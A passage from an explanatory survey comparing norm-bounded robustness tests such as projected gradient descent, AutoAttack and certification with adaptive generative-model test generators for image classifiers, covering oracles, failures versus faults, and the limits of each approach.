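# How well norm-bounded perturbation tests detect failures compared with adaptive, model-specific test generation

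## What a robustness test is and why it needs a known correct answer

A robustness test checks whether a machine-learning model still gives the correct answer after someone changes its input in a way that should not change the correct answer. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "castle", "palace" or "dog". Developers routinely measure how often such a network is right on ordinary pictures held back from training. In a robustness test, the tester goes on to alter a picture that the classifier labels correctly and checks whether the label changes.

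Robustness tests differ in how much they may change an input. A norm-bounded test keeps the change below a fixed numerical limit, usually so small that a person can hardly see the difference. An adaptive generator is a program that builds test inputs for one specific model. It uses the model's responses to guide its search through a much wider range of changes, such as a new background or a different pose. Most direct comparisons of the two approaches used image classifiers and date from before 2025.

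### Failures and faults

In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) deliberately built a classifier that tells castles from palaces by the sky, so that cloud means "castle" and clear blue means "palace". When it is given a picture of a palace on an overcast day, it returns "castle". That wrong answer is a failure, and the reliance on the sky is the fault that causes it. The same fault could cause thousands of failures on other pictures of palaces on overcast days.

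The distinction between failures and faults matters when comparing test methods. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) calls it highly misleading to rank methods by the failures they find, because two test sets with equal numbers of failures can expose very different numbers of faults. Faults are harder to count than failures, however. In ordinary software a programmer can often point to the defective line, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters that may mean nothing to a person individually. Researchers therefore infer faults from failures. For instance, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) groups misclassified inputs that share characteristics and treats each group as one fault, which it acknowledges is an approximation.

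### The oracle problem

To call an answer wrong, a tester needs a source of correct answers, which software engineers call an oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's work of 1978. The oracle for a program that squares its input is trivial, because the tester can check that the output equals the input times itself. But nobody has a formula for deciding whether a picture shows a palace. Dunn and colleagues point out that this is why people train a network in the first place, since anyone who could compute the correct label of every picture would not need an approximation. People can act as the oracle, but an automatic search produces far more pictures than anyone can afford to have labelled by hand.

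The usual way out is to borrow the answer from a picture that someone has already labelled. Dunn and colleagues set this out formally. Let $O(x)$ be the correct label of an input $x$, and $f_{pred}(x)$ the label that the model gives. A test fails when

$$f_{pred}(x) \neq O(x).$$

The tester starts from a seed $x$, an input whose correct label $O(x)$ is on record. A perturbation function $t(x, p)$ turns the seed into a new input, and the parameter $p$ specifies the change. A similarity constraint $d(p)$ returns true or false, and it must satisfy one condition: whenever $d(p)$ is true, $O(t(x,p)) = O(x)$. In words, a permitted change never alters the correct label. Testing then becomes a search for a value of $p$ such that

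$$d(p) \text{ is true} \quad \text{and} \quad f_{pred}(t(x,p)) \neq O(x).$$

Any such $p$ yields a failing test, and no person has to look at the new picture.

All of this depends on the condition attached to $d$, which testers assume but seldom check. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes its own version as a pragmatic compromise. Under it, an input passes if it is close enough to a correctly labelled input and the model gives both the same label. Human perception should determine what counts as close enough, but in practice testers use a numerical distance.

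A test input may also have no correct label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which a person can confidently assign a label from the task's domain. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, but the network will still label it as some animal, whereas a well-written square-root function rejects a negative number. Validity is a weaker requirement than realism, since a crudely edited image of a dog may look absurd but still clearly show a dog.

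### Norms and ε

In the commonest kind of test the perturbation is plain addition, $t(x,p) = x + p$. Here $p$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour value in the picture, and the tester limits its size. A norm is a way of measuring that size. The family in general use is

$$\|p\|_k = \Big(\sum_i |p_i|^k\Big)^{1/k}.$$

With $k = 2$, this is the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between the old picture and the new one. As $k$ grows without limit, it becomes the ℓ∞ norm, $\max_i |p_i|$, the largest change to any single value. The similarity constraint is $\|p\| \leq \varepsilon$ for some small constant ε, and the inputs that satisfy it form the norm ball around the seed.

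The choice of norm affects which changes a test allows. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Dunn and colleagues give 3 as a typical ℓ2 limit and 16/255 as a typical ℓ∞ limit, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each has 786,432 values in total. Under the ℓ2 limit, a tester can either turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged, or shift every value by a little under 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. The ℓ∞ limit doesn't allow any pixel to turn from black to white, but it allows every value to change by 16 of those steps, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about 56.

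These limits are conventions. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist such changes, uses an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Neither norm measures whether a change affects the meaning of a picture. If a dog moves a short way across a lawn, the correct label stays the same, but so many pixels change that the new picture lies far outside the ball. Conversely, Dunn and colleagues cite a pixel change that gives an image a different true class even though its ℓ2 size is 22, much less than the 56 just computed.

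### Generative models

Moving the dog requires a tool that edits content, such as a generative model. This is a network that learns from a collection of pictures to produce new ones like them, starting from a short list of numbers called the latent code. In a variational autoencoder, one network compresses each training picture into a code and another rebuilds the picture from it, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random codes into pictures and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step. Maryam, Biagiola and Stocco (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared all three types as sources of tests. On complex data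 such as ImageNet, diffusion models produced more valid inputs that a classifier got wrong than the other two did.

Two properties make these generative models useful to a tester. First, some accept a label as part of their input, so a request for a palace should produce a seed image whose correct label is already known. Second, a modest change to the latent code or to the early layers of the generator can shift an object or replace its background while the picture stays coherent. The similarity constraint then limits the size of the change inside the generator but not the size of the change in the pixels. The tester still has to assume that the changed image keeps the seed's label. In earlier experiments by Dunn and colleagues, people judged that around 80% of the tests made this way had kept it.

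### Which inputs, and how hard the search adapts

Strong norm-bounded tests also adapt to the model under test, so "norm-bounded" and "adaptive" are not opposites. For example, projected gradient descent uses the model's gradients to choose each step towards an error, then pulls the result back into the norm ball. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this standard method among the main attacks on classifiers. Any comparison of tests therefore has to consider both which inputs the tester permits and how far the search adapts to the model.

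| | Tests fixed without the model under test | Tests built from the model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Small norm ball** | A small perturbation computed on another network | Projected gradient descent |
| **Wider set of inputs** | Artificial fog added to every picture | Search through a generative model's latent code |

The top-left cell is stronger than it looks. Researchers have found universal perturbations, single small patterns that cause errors when added to most pictures, and NIST notes that these carry over from one network architecture to another. The fog in the cell beneath is the same for every model and isn't tuned to any weakness. Real attackers sometimes use simple methods too. In one case that NIST recounts, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as deliberate evasions, made with techniques such as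 cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) provides a recent example for the bottom-right cell, a tool that alters selected latent channels and keeps adjusting them until the classifier gives a wrong label.

Both axes are matters of degree. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes five levels of freedom for an attacker, from a change that no person could detect to an input with no restrictions. One intermediate case is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. He can crop the picture or add a border, because his viewers only want to see the fight. On the other axis, a search may see only the model's final labels, or see its confidence scores, or have full access to its parameters. The adaptive attack is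 at the far end of this axis. It is a search redesigned to defeat one particular defence, and it may still stay inside a norm ball throughout.

Gilmer and colleagues also explain why adaptation matters so much. A procedure that never consults the model defines a fixed distribution of inputs, so a developer can collect samples from it and train on them. If the procedure depends on the model's parameters, the distribution is no longer fixed. So a study that compares a ready-made perturbation with an adaptive latent search changes both the kind of perturbation and whether it adapts to the model, and readers can't tell from the result which change mattered.

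### Three ways a test can mislead

For a given fault, let $F$ be the set of inputs that reveal it, $A$ the set of inputs that the tester permits, and $T$ the part of $A$ that the search tries.

If $F$ and $A$ have no input in common, no search of $A$ can find the fault. This is a miss by constraint. Clouding over a blue sky changes thousands of pixels by far more than 16/255, so no picture in the ball around a sunny palace reveals that the classifier relies on the weather. Whether the test finds this fault depends on the seeds as well as ε. A collection that already included overcast palaces would expose it without any perturbation.

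If $F$ and $A$ do overlap but $T$ contains none of the revealing inputs, the result is a miss by search. Such misses have been common in the history of defences against small perturbations. NIST describes a series of published defences that looked sound under relatively weak attacks and then failed under stronger ones. Where the later attack kept to the same norm limit, the earlier attacks had been allowed to use the failing inputs but had not found them.

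The remaining error is the false alarm, where the search reports a failure because the model's label differs from the seed's, but the new input is invalid or its correct label has changed. The model may well have been right. Barr and colleagues would call such an oracle incomplete, meaning that it rejects some behaviour that a perfect oracle would accept. Wide searches clearly risk false alarms, but small norm balls can produce them too. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that an attack had altered within the usual 8/255 limit, and estimated that the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of them. The human study was small, and the attack had targeted an unusually robust network. The share could be lower for an ordinary classifier, because other work they cite found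 that perturbations made against robust networks mislead people more easily.

A larger ε lets the test detect some failures that a smaller bound would exclude, but it also admits more images whose correct label has changed, which the test can wrongly count as failures. More computing time helps the search find failures within the bound, but not those outside it.

### Adversarial training

Developers also use norm-bounded tests as training material. In adversarial training they search for the worst permitted change to each training picture and then adjust the network to label the altered picture correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues write the aim as

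$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq 8/255} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $L$ for a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the test and the outer minimum is the training. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 uses ten search steps per picture, which makes each round of training about nine times as expensive as usual.

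Adversarial training trades accuracy on unaltered pictures for robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly after the strongest perturbation a given search finds. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It scores 93.6% on unaltered pictures, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On average, the 98 models in that category score 12 percentage points lower on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of matching design. For more than half of the models, Bunzel had to base the matching-design comparison on a related design.

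Adversarially trained models are also useful for studying tests. Their training removes many of their weaknesses to small pixel changes, so if an adaptive generator's tests still make them fail, that is some evidence that the tests find different faults. This evidence is limited because even the best of these CIFAR-10 models misclassifies about a quarter of images under attack, and the remaining weaknesses could account for some of the failures.

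## How norm-bounded tests work and what they leave out

A norm-bounded test looks for a failure in the ball of radius ε around a seed image. The ball contains too many images to try them all. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and under the usual limit of 8/255 each can take up to 17 levels, so the ball can hold $17^{3072}$ images, a number with about 3,800 digits. Testers therefore either search the ball using the model's gradients or try to prove a property of the whole ball.

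### Projected gradient descent

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both testing and training. It tries to increase a number called the loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label $y$. When $p_y$ is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and when $p_y$ is 0.1 the loss is 2.3. For an ℓ∞ limit, each round of the search computes

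$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The steps are as follows.

1. The search starts at the seed or at a random point in the ball.
2. It computes the gradient $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for each colour value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. It moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
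4. The projection $\Pi$ pulls any value that is now more than ε from the seed back to the limit, and keeps all values between 0 and 1.

Suppose ε is 8/255, the step is 2/255 and one colour value starts at 100/255. If the gradient is positive every time, the first four steps raise the value to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step raises it to 110, and the projection returns it to 108. For an ℓ2 limit, the projection instead scales the whole perturbation down to length ε. An older and weaker method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size ε.

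PGD is not guaranteed to reach the worst point in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting searches from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better, though they conceded that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own networks. A stronger set of attacks later lowered the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of their network for MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, from 89.62% to 88.50%. These drops were far smaller than those for many other networks.

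### How a search misses failures inside the ball

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the stronger attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They trace many of PGD's misses to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

The loss can give PGD a gradient of zero even when the network is fragile. For example, a network that chooses between two labels gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct label scores 5 and the other scores 3, the correct label gets a probability of 0.88 and the gradient is informative. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the label the network returns for any picture, so the network is exactly as fragile as before. But the probability of the correct label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient becomes zero. PGD then has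 no direction to follow, so the tester records a pass.

Croce and Hein replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

$$\frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{correct}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{correct}}$ is the score of the correct label, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any wrong label, and $s_{\text{1st}}$ and $s_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 100, so the loss stays the same. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD from the same paper, begins with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. Over 43 networks, the most effective fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the new loss. Auto-PGD reduced these to 54.00% and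 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore exposed more failures than switching to Auto-PGD did.

AutoAttack, their full test, runs four searches:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at a particular wrong label, repeated for nine wrong labels.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and looks only at the network's scores, so a useless gradient can't mislead it.

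A picture counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already recommended scoring each picture by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the pictures, either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but scoring each picture against both gives 0%.

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for three published CIFAR-10 defences, at a limit of about 8/255. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network still labels correctly.

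| | Defence A | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 81.30 | 79.28 | 93.52 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 79.67 | 39.99 | 89.48 |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 41.16 | 32.34 | 0.00 |
| FAB | 40.73 | 79.28 | 0.00 |
| Square Attack | 47.99 | 20.44 | 35.82 |
| All four combined | 40.22 | 18.50 | 0.00 |
| Figure its developers published | 43.17 | 52.4 | 31.4 |

Defence C looks the most robust of the three when tested with the cross-entropy loss alone, but it has no robustness. FAB found no failures in defence B, while the random search did better than either gradient search. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had published for 48 of 49 networks with fixed behaviour. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Some developers had used only part of the test set, so sampling may explain a small part of the difference.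 In all these cases, the failing inputs were already inside the permitted ball.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, compared three methods on ordinary networks, limiting all three to the same balls so that only the search differed. On CIFAR-10, PGD found a failure around every randomly chosen seed. A coverage-guided method, designed to activate as many of the network's internal units as possible, found one around only 15% of them. On MNIST, the figures were 42% for PGD and almost zero for the coverage-guided method.

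### Adaptive attacks and the RobustBench leaderboard

AutoAttack runs the same four searches on every network. A defence may have a peculiarity that defeats all four, so testers also write adaptive attacks. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the tester should construct such an attack after the developer has fully specified the defence, and adapt it again if the developer then changes anything.

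By 2020 most developers who published a defence also reported an adaptive attack against it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen such defences from three leading conferences and bypassed all of them. The developers knew they should test adaptively but had stopped too early. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

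AutoAttack, which appeared a month later and needs no tuning, is compatible with that conclusion, because Croce and Hein claim only that it should be the minimum test for a new defence. An automatic test can catch the common mistakes, but a person still has to notice when a defence needs something else. Croce and Hein had to adjust AutoAttack for some randomised defences, which can give the same picture different labels on different runs. They averaged 20 gradients at each step, changed Square Attack to average over repeated runs, and dropped FAB because its perturbations stop so close to the point where the label flips that a little randomness can undo them. With the averaged gradients, they measured the robust accuracy of one such defence at 26.3%, compared with a published 52.8%.

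The RobustBench leaderboard, introduced in *RobustBench* (2020), scores every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, so that the scores are comparable. It also lists the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found, so a successful adaptive attack can correct an inflated score. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences in 2022, and proposes having a program assemble the set of attacks instead of using the fixed four.

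In July 2026 Bunzel still called RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its test, the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation classified 59.53% of images correctly under attack at 8/255, compared with 75.28% for the best one in Bunzel's review. A fixed test lets researchers compare results six years apart, but it also gives developers a fixed target. A defence could in principle do well against AutoAttack's four searches without being equally robust to a fifth.

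### What a pass means, and what certification adds

If a network passes AutoAttack on a seed, the attack's four searches found no failure within ε of that seed, but one may still exist. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower the measured figure.

Formal certification works from the other side. It tries to prove that no input in the ball can fail. For a simple linear classifier with two labels, the proof takes one line. Let the margin $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$ be the score of the correct label minus the score of the other one. For every perturbation $p$ with $\|p\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon$,

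$$m(x+p) = m(x) + \sum_i w_i p_i \;\geq\; m(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the network gives the correct label everywhere in the ball, including at points no search would have visited. A deep network isn't linear, so a verifier works through it layer by layer to calculate a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is negative, the network may fail somewhere in the ball, or the bound may be too loose. Randomised smoothing instead labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. Its guarantee applies to this voting procedure and holds with a stated high probability.

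The two kinds of result bracket the truth:

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's evaluation, the developers proved that at least 93.32% of the test pictures are safe within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The network still classified 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack, so only about 64 of the 10,000 pictures remain undecided. Few networks have figures this close. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large perturbations.

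Mądry and colleagues also describe a guarantee, reasoning that if the worst-case loss is small, no permitted attack works. This holds for the true worst-case loss, but PGD only estimates that loss, so training against PGD doesn't certify that a model is robust.

Even a certificate covers only the seeds that the tester chose. Huang and colleagues define a model's global robustness as an average over all regions of the input space, weighted by how often real inputs fall in each. They say that estimating it takes an extremely large amount of computation, since it means measuring a very large number of separate balls. A pass on 10,000 test pictures covers only 10,000 small balls under one norm, and whether it predicts robustness to anything else has to be tested empirically.

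### Changes that don't fit in the ball

Stronger searches and proofs do nothing about misses by constraint. How much the constraint excludes is a matter of simple arithmetic.

Take a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. It has 150,528 values. Under an ℓ2 limit of 3, the root-mean-square change per value can be at most

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0077 \approx \frac{2}{255}.$$

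Now recolour a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, about a twentieth of the picture, by changing each of its 7,500 values by 0.5. The size of this change is

$$\sqrt{7{,}500 \times 0.5^2} \approx 43.3,$$

or more than fourteen times the limit. To stay within 3, the tester could recolour only 12 pixels that strongly.

Moving an object produces a change with an even larger norm, because pixels change both where the object was and where it goes. If a plain square of 50 × 50 pixels differs from a plain background by 0.5 in every channel, moving it by its own width produces a change with a norm of about 61. Moving it by a single pixel changes only two columns of 50 pixels, but the norm is still 8.7, well outside the ball, even though no person would notice the shift. Brightening the whole picture by 5/255, which is also hard to see, gives a norm of 7.6.

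An ℓ∞ limit excludes different changes. A limit of 8/255 would allow the brightening but exclude recolouring the patch, which changes individual values by 127.5/255, about 32 times the 4/255 limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet.

Norm-bounded tests cannot produce a different scene, such as one with a new background, a turned head or an object in another colour. Dunn and colleagues note that these tests can only expose faults that break the rule that changing each pixel by up to ε should not change the answer. A classifier that relies on the sky can obey this rule around every seed, in which case the tests would miss its fault. An adaptive attack that stays within the same limit would also miss it.

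### When the ball is too large

Raising ε to 43 or more would bring the recoloured patch inside the ball, but the ball would also grow in every other direction. It would then include an enormous number of other pictures, some of which have a different correct label.

In the extreme case of an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, every value in every picture can move to 0.5, which produces a uniform grey rectangle. The same rectangle is therefore in the ball around every picture of a cat and every picture of a lorry. No network can pass the test on both, because it would have to label the rectangle a cat when the seed is a cat and a lorry when the seed is a lorry.

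Huang and colleagues avoid such conflicts by measuring how far apart pictures with different labels are in each dataset. If the distance is always at least $2r$, they take $r$ as the largest safe radius. Their limits are 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. The usual limit for MNIST in Croce and Hein's tests is 0.3. Huang and colleagues regard their method as a guarantee that the label stays correct, which seems too strong, because the distance between existing pictures doesn't determine the correct label of an artificial picture between them. At nearly the same radius for CIFAR-10, people in the small study by Bartoldson and colleagues already rejected some of the borrowed labels.

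When the correct label changes inside the ball, two things can happen. The model may change its answer too, in which case it is right and the test records a false alarm. Or the model may keep its old answer. It is now wrong, and the test records a pass. This second error is an invariance failure, since the model ignores a change that matters. Formally, there is an input $x'$ in the ball with

$$O(x') \neq O(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f_{pred}(x') = f_{pred}(x).$$

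A network can fail by keeping the same answer when a change to a picture alters its correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to this problem, and Tramèr and others developed it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They changed pictures enough for people to label them differently, while staying inside norm balls where the network's answer was certified not to change. The certificate therefore proved that the network got the changed pictures wrong. Adversarial training with too large an ε can make the problem worse by teaching the network to ignore real differences.

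The ball must therefore be small enough that the label holds in every direction, including those in which an image's meaning changes fastest. A ball that small excludes harmless changes that alter many pixels.

### Why the tests remain useful

The same narrowness gives norm-bounded tests several advantages. "Within 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm" has one meaning, so laboratories can check each other's results without agreeing on what counts as a natural picture or which image generator to use. AutoAttack keeps its settings fixed across networks and datasets, so two people who test the same network should get nearly the same score. When ε is small and a person can barely see the change, we have little reason to doubt the label borrowed from the original image, although researchers have had to measure how often it fails. Researchers can also prove theorems about a norm ball because it is precisely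 defined, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of "every reasonable photograph of a palace".

Norm-bounded tests are also fast enough for a developer to run after every change to a network. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, PGD took about 9 seconds on average on CIFAR-10, compared with nearly two hours for the coverage-guided method that found far fewer failures.

The ball is also the right set of inputs for some purposes, such as testing against an attacker who adds faint noise to a file. But high robust accuracy does not show that a model is reliable in general.

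### Choosing better seeds and combining conditions

A norm-bounded test covers only the regions around its seeds, so testers can get more out of it by choosing the seeds carefully. They usually pick them at random. Huang and colleagues instead prefer seeds that are typical of the data and likely to be fragile. To estimate how typical a picture is, they compress it with the encoder of a variational autoencoder and estimate how dense the training data are around the resulting code. Measuring robustness directly would use up the testing budget they are trying to save, so they estimate fragility with an indicator that takes little compute, such as how close the network's output for the seed is to its output for any picture with a different label. The correlation between this indicator and measured robustness ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across five datasets. They multiply the density estimate by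 the fragility indicator and test the pictures with the highest scores.

The selection helped a lot on MNIST, where PGD found failures for 79% of the selected seeds and 42% of the random ones. The other four datasets had little room for improvement, because PGD already succeeded on at least 95% of random seeds. All the networks tested were ordinary ones, which fail easily. On all five datasets, the selection moved the tests towards typical pictures. On CIFAR-10, the selected seeds lay in regions about twelve times as dense as those around the random seeds.

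Huang and colleagues also replaced PGD with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered pictures and repeatedly mixes and mutates the best. It first searches for pictures that the model misclassifies, then for misclassified pictures that look more like the seed. Its pictures were closer to the originals than PGD's by a standard measure of image quality. However, the algorithm was slower and found failures around 68% of the selected MNIST seeds, compared with 79% for PGD.

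Better seeds make the search more efficient, but they don't enlarge the norm ball around any seed. They can help find a failure that the norm bound would otherwise exclude, but only if one of them already shows the condition that reveals it. Preferring typical images may make that less likely. If palaces under cloud are rare in the data, for example, the density estimate will tend to rank them lower.

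Another limitation is that most tests vary only one thing at a time. A lane-detection system may handle fog and motion blur separately but fail when they occur together. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests such combinations, bounding changes such as blur, zoom and brightness by severity level rather than by a norm. Three kinds of change with six levels each, including zero, give 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 that involve at most two changes and predicts the results for the other 125.

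If the changes acted independently, we could multiply the accuracies under each one, so a network that is right 90% of the time under one change, 80% under a second and 70% under a third would be right about 50% of the time under all three. Since real changes interact, Arif and colleagues train a random forest, a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees, on the results they have. On four image tasks and one language task, this required 60–80% fewer runs of the model, and the error in estimated robustness over groups of conditions was mostly under 7 percentage points. For the harshest combinations, all of which were predicted rather than tested, the largest error was about 11 points.

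These estimates are averages over pictures, so they can't replace a search for the worst case. The method also requires changes that can be divided into meaningful levels, which rules out perturbations computed from gradients. A high severity may make a picture unrecognisable, and the automatic quality score that Arif and colleagues tried sometimes gave the same value to a clear picture and an unrecognisable one. They recommend the tool for exploring a family of changes that a person has already specified, and it will not discover new families.

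## How adaptive generators build tests for a particular model

To check whether a classifier relies on the sky, a tester needs pictures of the same palace under different skies. An adaptive generator makes such pictures by combining two programs. One draws a picture from a set of adjustable numbers, and the other searches for values that make the model under test give a wrong answer. Existing methods differ in how they draw the picture, how much access to the model the search requires, and how they try to keep the seed's label correct.

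### Perturbing the layers of an image generator

Dunn and colleagues generate their images with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that other researchers had already trained on ImageNet. BigGAN takes a random latent code and a class label and passes them through 18 layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output, and the last layer outputs the image. Building one test takes six steps.

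1. Draw a random latent code $z$ and choose a class $y$, such as "palace".
2. Run the generator to get a seed picture, and take $y$ as its correct label. Discard the seed if the classifier already gets it wrong.
3. Choose a wrong label $t$ as the target, such as "castle".
4. Add a perturbation, which starts at zero, to the activations of the chosen layers and redraw the picture.
5. Compute how the classifier's output would respond to a small change in each perturbed activation, and adjust the perturbation in the direction that favours the target.
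6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the classifier returns the target label, and accept the test if the total perturbation is still small.

In symbols, let $g_i$ be the $i$-th layer and $a_{i-1}$ the activations it receives. The method replaces each layer with

$$g_i'(a_{i-1}) = g_i(a_{i-1}) + p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the perturbation at that layer. The similarity constraint is $\|(p_0, p_1, \dots, p_n)\|_2 < \varepsilon$, which means that the tester joins all the perturbations into one long list and limits its straight-line length. The term $p_0$ is a perturbation of the latent code itself.

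The addition happens inside the generator, so the remaining layers process the altered activations as they would any others. A perturbation added directly to the pixels doesn't pass through these layers. If a change in an early layer widens a tower, for example, the later layers can fill the extra width with stone and give it a clean edge.

The search minimises the loss

$$L(p) = \max_{j \neq t} f_j(x) - f_t(x) + c,$$

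where $x$ is the redrawn picture, $f_j(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in label $j$, and $c$ is a margin that the tester chooses. Suppose $c$ is 0.3 and the classifier starts with a confidence of 0.7 in "palace" and 0.2 in "castle". The loss is then 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the search brings "palace" down to 0.3 and "castle" up to 0.65, the loss is −0.05. A negative loss means that the target leads every other label by more than the margin, so the search stops. The margin rules out tests that the classifier only just gets wrong.

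Choosing the target class in advance makes the result easier to interpret, because the tester can compare the seed with the finished test to see what changed as the label went from "palace" to "castle". If clouds keep appearing, the classifier probably relies on the sky. The loss has no term for clouds, so a person has to infer this fault from a set of failures.

The method needs the classifier's gradients as well as the generator's. On one graphics processor, a test took 0.8 minutes on average.

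### Keeping the perturbation small

*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) describes how an earlier version of the method limited the size of the perturbation. The limit starts at 1. After every step, the program multiplies the limit by 1.03 and adds 0.1, and it scales the perturbation down if it is longer than the limit. The limit is about 2.5 after 10 steps, 16 after 50 and 80 after 100. A typical search takes around 100 steps and about a minute.

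Because the limit grows slowly, the search tends to stop near the smallest perturbation that works. A faster schedule would save time but produce larger changes, which are more likely to alter the correct label. The 2021 version doesn't need a separate penalty for size because the perturbation starts at zero and grows slowly enough.

A single limit on the total perturbation only makes sense if a change of a given size has roughly the same effect everywhere in the generator. Adding 0.5 is a moderate change to an activation that normally ranges from −1 to 1, but it pushes one that ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 far outside the values the later layers were trained on. The 2020 version therefore multiplies each perturbation by the standard deviation of the activation it applies to.

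All of this preserves the seed's label, so that label must already be correct. In the 2020 experiments, a majority of five human judges rejected about 53 of every 192 unperturbed pictures for not showing the intended class, although the classifier had given all of them the intended label. The rejected seeds were dropped from those experiments, but a fully automatic test would have kept them.

### Why early layers move objects and late layers change texture

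Image generators start with a coarse grid and refine it. One face generator in the 2020 experiments starts with a 4 × 4 grid that has 512 activations at each position. Later stages double the grid's width and height to 8 × 8, then 16 × 16, and so on up to the final image of 512 × 512 pixels.

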